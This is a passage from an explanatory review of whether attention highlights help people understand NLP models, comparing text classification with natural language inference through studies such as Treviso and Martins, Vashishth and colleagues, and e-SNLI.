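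In one example, the model failed to predict cardiovascular disease in a 30-year-old woman who smoked. Physicians thought it gave too much attention to her age and her cholesterol, which was not at a worrying level, and too little to smoking. After further rounds of feedback, attention to smoking rose and the model made the correct prediction. This shows how the method is supposed to work, but one selected case isn't enough to tell how often it does. The paper's main text also doesn't report how many annotators took part.

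Correcting attention may be less effective in a text classifier. The health model multiplies its weights by simple representations of the original measurements, so reducing the attention to age directly reduces age's contribution. In a recurrent text classifier, the vector for each word also contains information from neighbouring words. If people lowered the attention on "sick", the model might still get the same misleading signal from the vector for "article" or "done", in which case the highlight would look better but the prediction would not change.

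The health model's weights on individual measurements can also be negative, so they are not attention weights in the usual sense. Human guidance on attention has nevertheless helped text classifiers. For instance, the rationale training by Zhong and colleagues improved accuracy on news sentences. Kanchinadam, Westpfahl and colleagues combined such training with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next examples for people to label. Their paper, *Rationale-based Human-in-the-Loop via Supervised Attention* (2020), reports better classification on insurance data with the same or a smaller labelling budget. People supply reasons for a label in this kind of training, so the gain does not show that they can find mistakes by inspecting a model's highlights.

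### How often real users took part

Many methods for correcting models have been tested with people, but hardly any of those tests involved attention. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to correct models that process text. Most of the models were text classifiers, often simple ones, and only two studies used pre-trained language models such as BERT. Ten studies used real participants, seven with people the researchers had selected and three with crowdworkers. Four others simulated the feedback. The remaining study, the only one with feedback on attention, concerned questions about tables. People were meant to mark where in the question and the table the model should focus, but the survey lists the study's participants as "not reported".

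Simulated feedback shows whether a method could work if people gave reliable answers. In one of the four studies, an algorithm chose 20% of the words in each text as relevant, and the simulated user corrected the explanation to match. Real feedback is less consistent. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, people tend to focus on the few words that differ most from their expectations and are not good at adjusting numerical weights.

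People can still improve a model when its mistakes are visible. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, crowdworkers looked at LIME's explanations of ten predictions by a classifier of newsgroup posts and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers then removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. This process ran for three rounds, and the classifier worked better on new kinds of text after each one.

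This success depended on a mistake that people could see and describe as a list of words. The newsgroup data contain obvious false clues, such as punctuation that happens to be more common in one group. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report criticism that many debugging experiments use problems of this kind, which simple text cleaning could fix. Feedback tends to improve a model only slightly if the model is already fairly good.

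How easily people can correct a model also depends on its type. Several of the studies used Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that stores a fixed weight for each word and label. A user who lowers the weight of "sick" for the label "toxic" predictably changes the model on every later comment. Users can't edit an attention weight like this because the model calculates a new one for each text. To make a correction last, developers have to change the network that produces the weights and test whether its predictions have improved on texts that nobody corrected.

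## Do highlights help on text classification but not on natural language inference?

Highlights may help people less on natural language inference (NLI) than on text classification, but the available studies don't establish that they help only on text classification. That would take an experiment comparing people with and without highlights on both tasks. Treviso and Martins tested people on both tasks and included attention among the explanations, but neither test had a group without explanations.

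### Guessing labels from a few words

Treviso and Martins drew 200 film reviews from IMDB and 200 sentence pairs from SNLI. Two annotators judged the reviews and two others judged the sentence pairs. For each review, annotators saw only a few words, shuffled and displayed as a word cloud. For each sentence pair, they saw a few words from the premise in the same format, along with the whole hypothesis. They guessed the label and ticked a box when unsure.

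The table shows how often their guesses matched the classifier's output and how often they matched the correct label. "Attention" means the five words (for IMDB) or four words (for SNLI) with the largest attention weights in a recurrent classifier. The "trained explainer" is a network that learned to pick words from which a simple program could recover the classifier's output. The words in the last row came from people who were explaining the correct label, so that row has no score for matching the classifier.

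| Words chosen by | IMDB: matched model | IMDB: correct label | IMDB: unsure | SNLI: matched model | SNLI: correct label | SNLI: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 89.25% | 88.25% | 23% | 72.00% | 82.75% | 25% |
| Gradients | 73.50% | 73.00% | 17% | 65.75% | 76.75% | 32% |
| Trained explainer | 96.75% | 89.25% | 12% | 58.00% | 70.00% | 65% |
| People | – | – | – | – | 83.25% | 34% |

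When shown attention highlights, annotators matched the model 17 points less often on SNLI than on IMDB, but they gave the correct label only 5.5 points less often. Part of the 17-point gap comes from the classifier's accuracy, which was 78% on SNLI and 92% on IMDB, so even someone who labelled every text correctly would match it less often on SNLI. Treviso and Martins also removed the neutral pairs, and their agreement statistics suggest that annotators chose only between entailment and contradiction. The classifier was trained on all three labels, so annotators limited to those two could not match it when it predicted "neutral".

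A second test, in which a simple program replaced the human reader, gives a better idea of the missing baseline. On IMDB, the program matched the classifier on 67.3% of reviews when given random words and on 93.1% when given the words with the most attention. On SNLI, the figures were 75.8% and 78.7%. The benefit appears large on text classification and small on NLI, but the program could already match about 74% of the SNLI outputs from the hypothesis alone, which left less room for the premise words to improve its score. People may also have got much of their score from the hypothesis.

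The words chosen by the trained explainer can tell a person much less than they tell a program. On SNLI, the explainer's partner program recovered 93.5% of the classifier's outputs from the hypothesis and fewer than three premise words, while people recovered 58%. On IMDB, the program recovered 98.5% and people 96.75%. Words that signal sentiment to a program usually signal it to people too, but on SNLI the explainer and the program had apparently learned associations that people couldn't guess.

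Showing more words also helped on SNLI but not on IMDB. One version of the classifier used attention that can give a word a weight of exactly zero, so Treviso and Martins could show every word with a weight above zero. On SNLI, this meant showing an average of 12.9 words, nearly the whole premise, instead of 4, and the share of correct labels rose from 80.5% to 87%. On IMDB, going from 5 words to 27 lowered the share slightly, from 85.75% to 84%. With only two annotators per task, these differences are suggestive at best.

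Experiments on a single task don't settle the question either. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people checked a legal claim against a contract, which is close to deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis. Highlights on the input did not improve their decisions. But explanations have also failed to help on text classification. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants edit hotel reviews and see how a classifier's predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted its output on new reviews only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help, even for a linear model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured how well people predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations, both for a given input and for an altered version of it. On text, none of the five methods clearly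 improved both kinds of prediction, though one, called Prototype, helped with altered inputs. LIME helped with both kinds on tabular data. Pruthi and colleagues found no benefit from attention on film reviews. The word highlights that Nguyen tested in 2018 did help people predict a review classifier's output, but they did not come from attention.

### Two marked words and the relation between them

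There is still a good reason to expect a difference. In the review "the acting was terrible", a highlight on "terrible" nearly gives the sentiment, because the word is negative in almost any review. Now take the premise "A man is running along a beach" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping on the sand". A highlight on "running" and "sleeping" shows which words matter, but not that they conflict. Similar highlights would suit the other two labels:

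| Hypothesis | Highlighted words | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A man is sleeping on the sand | running, sleeping | Contradiction |
| A man is moving | running, moving | Entailment |
| A man is training for a race | running, training | Neutral |

Most readers can supply the missing relation because they know that a running man is moving. But this gives them the correct label, which may differ from the model's. If the model wrongly labeled the second pair a contradiction, the same two words could be highlighted dark, and the reader would predict that the model chose entailment.

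The model may also have ignored the relation. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that "sleeping" appears mostly in SNLI hypotheses that contradict their premise. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, much as the hotel-review classifier learned to treat "Chicago" as a sign of deception. A network given only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI labels right. A reader who sees "running" and "sleeping" highlighted will probably assume that the model compared them.

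Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argue that word highlights suit sentiment analysis but not NLI, where the decision depends on interactions between words. In one of their test pairs, the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". Changing the hypothesis to "The manager encouraged the secretary" removes the entailment, but "manager", "encouraged" and "secretary" are still the words to highlight.

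They tested this argument without human participants, by comparing gradient-based word scores with influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. They removed one word from a text and checked how many of the most influential training examples stayed the same. On sentiment, as they expected, removing the word that most supported the prediction changed the list more than removing the word that most opposed it. On NLI, the reverse happened. Among the top 0.1% of training examples, 46% stayed after they removed the supporting word and 33% after they removed the opposing one.

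This shows that the two methods disagree on NLI, but not which one is wrong. The NLI test had only 30 examples, all from a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. Han and colleagues suggest showing people influential training examples instead of word highlights, but such examples did not improve decisions in the contract study either.

Another remedy is to show connections between words. Some NLI models calculate an attention weight for every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli studied one of these in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018). They measured how strongly the model's score for its chosen label reacts to a small change in each pairing:

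importance of pairing (i, j) = |change in the label's score / change in e_ij|

Here e_ij is the similarity between premise word i and hypothesis word j, which the model uses to calculate its attention. In one contradiction, this measure picked out the pairing of "is playing" with "taking a nap". They write that the attention weights alone revealed little. A display could draw a line between the two phrases, but the line wouldn't show that they conflict.

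*Input Feature Explanations*, a 2024 evaluation framework, compared single words with pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. It scored them with attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. Pairs agreed better with human reasoning than single words did, but the methods still had trouble choosing pairs that people would find sensible. The study tested whether explanations help predict an output by giving them to another model, so it doesn't show that people would benefit.

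### Attention as a gate

Research on the models themselves seems to favour attention highlights on NLI. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text works as a gate, a component that controls how much of a signal passes through. A gated layer has the form:

output = f(X) × σ(g(X))

The function f transforms the input X, g calculates a score from the same input, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. In a single-text classifier, f leaves each word's vector unchanged and g is the attention score, c · tanh(W h_i + b). Softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1, replaces σ. Each word's score therefore depends only on its own vector and on values fixed during training.

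In their NLI model, the score has an extra term:

score_i = c · tanh(W₁ h_i + W₂ q)

The vector q represents the hypothesis. The largest weight may fall on "running" if the hypothesis says the man is asleep, and on "beach" if it says he is in an office. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that weights can reflect a model's reasoning for paired texts but not for single texts.

The comparison with a gate correctly describes the formula, except that softmax makes each word's weight depend on the other words' scores. But the conclusion goes too far, because a gate that lets through "terrible" and blocks "the" still determines what reaches the output. The Diversity LSTM of Mohankumar and colleagues, trained to give different words more distinct vectors, is a counterexample. It has the same attention layer as their ordinary LSTM, but shuffling its attention weights changed the output substantially,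 even on single texts. Whether the weights matter must therefore also depend on how much the encoder has mixed the words together.

### Accuracy with shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues tested their argument by permuting the weights of trained models and measuring accuracy again. The table shows the results for recurrent classifiers that calculate attention with the formulas above.

| Dataset | Task | Original accuracy | Points lost | Accuracy with permuted weights |
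|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Text classification | 96.4% | 0.9 | 95.5% |
| IMDB | Text classification | 90.7% | 5.1 | 85.6% |
| Yelp | Text classification | 66.7% | 7.8 | 58.9% |
| SNLI | NLI | 75.7% | 41.0 | 34.7% |
| MultiNLI | NLI | 61.1% | 27.6 | 33.5% |

Guessing among three equally common labels would give 33.3%, so the NLI models fell almost to chance. Models that Vashishth and colleagues trained with equal weights from the start showed the same contrast, losing 0.8 points on IMDB and 41.8 on SNLI.

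The design of the NLI model probably explains much of this loss. Only the weighted sum of the premise vectors reaches the output layer, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the output layer receives no information about the hypothesis, and with permuted weights it receives almost none. A model in which the hypothesis also reached the output layer by another route might lose much less, because the hypothesis alone was enough for 67% accuracy on SNLI.

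The contrast also disappears in transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues permuted the attention weights in BERT, accuracy fell substantially on both single-text and text-pair tasks. The gating argument doesn't apply to BERT because each token's weights depend on how it compares with the other tokens. The results for recurrent classifiers therefore don't support a general rule that attention matters on NLI but not on text classification.

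### Important to the model, unclear to the reader

A model's output can depend more on attention weights in NLI than in text classification, even if highlights based on those weights are less informative to people. The permutation test measures whether the output depends on the weights, but a highlight helps only if a reader can interpret them.

In the NLI model above, the weights have to help distinguish the labels as well as select important words. Suppose the premise is again "A man is running along a beach". If the hypotheses "A man is sleeping" and "A man is moving" produced identical weights, the output layer would receive identical sums and return the same label for both. To label both correctly, the model has to weight the premise differently for each hypothesis. It might put 0.7 on "running" and 0.1 on "beach" for the contradiction, and 0.5 and 0.3 for the entailment. The output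 layer can learn to map this difference to different labels, but a reader sees "running" as the darkest word both times and has no reason to connect a slightly paler shade with entailment.

This model also puts attention weights only on the premise, so "sleeping", which is in the hypothesis, would have no colour even though the decision depends on it.

Vashishth and colleagues asked people to rate highlights on paired texts, but the pairs were bAbI stories and questions. If the question is where Sandra is, a highlighted "garden" is the answer, so bAbI is closer to the "terrible" example than to NLI. Mohankumar and colleagues collected ratings on SNLI, but people only chose which of two highlights they preferred.

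### What people write when they explain an inference

Written explanations show what highlighted words leave out. To create e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues added explanations to all of SNLI's roughly 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers saw each pair with its correct label, marked the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation. They had to reuse at least half of the marked words and add others, because Camburu and colleagues wanted them to state how the marked words were connected.

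In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes the adult as "empty-handed". A highlight could mark "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The written explanation adds that holding a stick means using one's hands. No highlight could show this link, because it appears in neither the premise nor the hypothesis.

A network given only the written explanations recovered the label 96.8% of the time. Correct explanations were also harder to produce than correct labels from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, a network given only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, but a similar network generated only about seven correct explanations.

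People's markings in e-SNLI also depended on the instructions. Workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction and at least one premise word for an entailment, and they could mark only the hypothesis for a neutral pair. If an experiment displayed these markings to people, an uncoloured premise could reveal that the label was "neutral" without explaining why. The same rules complicate comparisons with attention. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared a recurrent model's attention between the two sentences with the e-SNLI markings and found only a loose relation.

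People can also mark the same words for different reasons. *LITEX* (2025) gives an example in which two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" and chose the same label. One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other reasoned that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

To measure how common this is, LITEX sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reason, including word meaning, sentence structure, logical conflict, everyday facts and information missing from the premise. Each pair had three written explanations for the same label, and in 613 pairs (61.2%) they fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. One annotator did the sorting, but agreed closely with a second on a separate sample (kappa of 0.86). A few long explanations contained several reasons, so not every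 mixed pair reflects a disagreement between people.

Neutral pairs are particularly hard to explain with highlights, because a pair is often neutral when the premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis. If the premise says that a man is running and the hypothesis says that he is training for a race, a highlight can mark "training for a race" in the hypothesis, but the premise has no text about training to mark.

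Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, calls marked words "evidence" and points out that evidence doesn't show how it leads to a label. This is also true in sentiment classification, but the step from "terrible" to "negative" is so short that most readers won't notice it is missing. Tan also warns that written explanations can leave out the reasoning too. One e-SNLI worker justified the hypothesis that men are attending a festival by writing that the men are attending the festival.

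### Other reasons for a difference between tasks

Even if an experiment found that highlights helped on film reviews and not on NLI, the relation between words might not be the cause. The two tasks differ in several other ways:

- **Text length.** IMDB reviews in the experiment by Treviso and Martins averaged 280 words, while SNLI premises averaged 14. Highlights can save a lot of reading in a review but hardly any in a single sentence.
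- **Unaided accuracy.** Highlights have less room to help on whichever task people already do better without them.
- **Difficulty.** A hard pair may require knowledge that the reader lacks. Marking the right words in a contract won't help someone who doesn't know what a legal term means.
- **Grasp of the labels.** Most people know what a positive review is, but "neutral" in NLI means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. A participant may choose "entailment" for a statement that is merely likely, and no highlight would correct that misunderstanding.

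Researchers could reduce these differences by choosing reviews and sentence pairs that are similar in length and that people label about equally accurately without help, and by giving participants practice with the labels. They would then need to compare highlights with plain text on both tasks and test whether the gains differ. A statistically significant gain on one task and a nonsignificant gain on the other would not be enough to show a difference.

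Suppose highlights raise accuracy by 6 points on reviews and 2 points on NLI, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only the gain on reviews is significant. The difference between the gains is 4 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance. If each participant sees only one task and one display, detecting a difference between the gains takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a gain of the same size on one task.
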